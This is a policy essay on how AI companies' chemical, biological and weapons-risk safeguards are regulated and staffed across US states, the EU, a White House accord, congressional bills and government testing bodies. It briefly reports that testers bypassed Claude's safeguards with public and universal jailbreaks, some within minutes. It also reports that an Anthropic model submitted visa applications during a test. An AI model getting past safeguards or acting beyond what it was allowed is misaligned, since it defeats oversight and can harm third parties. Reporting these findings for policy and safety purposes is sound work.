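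Every signatory to the code must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers the same four. SB 53 does not mention manipulation, so Anthropic seems to have written the framework with Europe in mind as well as California.

Signatories also agree to give the people responsible for managing these risks adequate resources, including staff, and to use evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the subject. A company that tested its model's knowledge of nerve agents without any chemists would struggle to meet this second requirement. The requirement applies only to people who evaluate models, and the code does not specify how many analysts should review users' conversations or what they should know about weapons.

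| | California | New York | Illinois (engrossed text) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CBRN weapons** | Included | Probably included | Included | Included |
| **Safety plan** | Published | Published from 2027 | Published from 2028 | Sent to the regulator |
| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Outside checks** | Company describes its use of outside testers | No audit | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
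| **Staffing** | No rule | No known rule | Audit considers the authority of senior staff | Adequate staff and qualified evaluators |

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangers including biological and chemical threats, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers. The article does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons.

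The new weapons analysts would belong mainly to the first layer, because they would run the monitoring. The second layer calls for people who test the analysts' systems. Those tests could include checking what the monitoring covers, which might have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the first board committee meeting by then. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the controls in terms of models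 that enter computer systems unexpectedly, so biological and chemical misuse may not come first.

No law enforces any of this. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The administration can still put pressure on a company. In October its AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traced the task force's first action to an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had already shown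 how much business the government can take away without an AI safety law. But this pressure depends on what officials care about at the time, and they are much less likely to notice a badly staffed biology team than a bogus visa application.

### Bills in Congress

Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, proposed national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. One of its aims was to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

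By 4 December there were two stronger alternatives to the revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Of the three, it would probably show the government the most about day-to-day enforcement, if the evaluators could see the analysts' decisions as well as the models.

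### Government testing bodies

Two government bodies already test advanced models for chemical and biological dangers. The US Commerce Department has told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to concentrate on risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The UK AI Security Institute has specialists in chemistry and biology who measure models' knowledge and try to get past their safeguards.

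In November 2024 the two published a joint test of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biological research skills among other subjects. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, and most worked. The British institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For biological misuse, its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Safeguards had evidently improved, but that is still a short time for someone planning a weapon.

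These tests provide the independent technical scrutiny that the state laws mostly lack, but they depend on companies' cooperation. An executive order in June 2026 offered security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to stop a release.

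Testing a model before release also reveals little about the analysts who review its users afterwards. A government tester could check the analysts' work by opening an ordinary account, spreading a simulated weapons project over several weeks and measuring how long the company took to notice. Neither body appears to have published such a test.

### Companies judging their own products

The Next Web called the present arrangement "a strange kind of self-regulation", in which the firms that build a dangerous capability also decide how to restrict it. It wrote in July that safety recruitment was happening without a comprehensive US law. That was fair to say of Congress, but it left out the three states.

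There are good reasons for at least some weapons experts to work inside the companies. A company can block an answer in seconds and close an account the same day. It also has the earlier conversations, payment details and links to other accounts that help distinguish a researcher from an attacker. A government agency would normally need legal authority to see private conversations, and many users would object strongly to officials routinely reading them.

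But Anthropic also earns money from those conversations. If its filters block too much, it loses scientists as customers, whereas a biological attack would harm everyone. Anthropic could sincerely want to prevent an attack and still be too quick to believe its safeguards are adequate. Amodei himself ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after hostile states, according to The Next Web.

The first argument supports having companies read the conversations, and the second supports having someone else check how well they do it. Banking has long combined the two. Bank employees do the daily work, but US law requires banks to appoint a person responsible for preventing money laundering, train their staff, arrange independent testing and report suspicious transactions to the government.

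Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested a Wall Street-style watchdog for advanced models. Rules like those for banks could require AI companies to name a head of weapons risk and report serious suspicions before anyone is hurt. But banks often report harmless customers to protect themselves, and an AI company might do the same to virologists. A false report about biological weapons could also do far more damage to a scientist than one about an unusual bank transfer. Even so, a rule that required reports only of suspicions an analyst had confirmed would fill a clear gap in the state laws.

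### Whether experts are leaving government

Nobody seems to have published a count of weapons specialists who have moved from government to AI companies, so it is hard to tell the size of the talent drain that Axios describes.

The Next Web supported the point by saying that fewer than one in a hundred AI PhDs go into government. It gave no source, but the claim is plausible, because Stanford University's 2023 AI Index reported that about 0.7% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took government jobs. However, the figure covers the first jobs of people who studied AI, so it would not include a chemist who leaves a defence laboratory after 15 years. A low share also does not show that anyone has left government, since most of these graduates never worked there.

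The figure does support the narrower worry that governments will struggle to find people who understand the models. A regulator needs expertise in the models as well as in weapons, and few people have both.

Pay gives companies an advantage. The main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, well short of the starting salary for any of Anthropic's four weapons jobs. The comparison is imperfect, because contractors run most of the national laboratories and set pay separately. Some specialists will also stay for the classified work or because they prefer public service. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned security clearances and classified reports in their advertisements, and were clearly hoping to attract people from national security work.

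Someone who spent years studying nerve agents for a defence laboratory may prevent more harm by moving to Anthropic to work on a model that millions of people use, and could later return to government knowing how AI companies operate. The public loses most when the person leaving was one of the few who could have checked the company's work. The Illinois auditors, New York's new office and any federal regulator may soon compete with Anthropic for such people.
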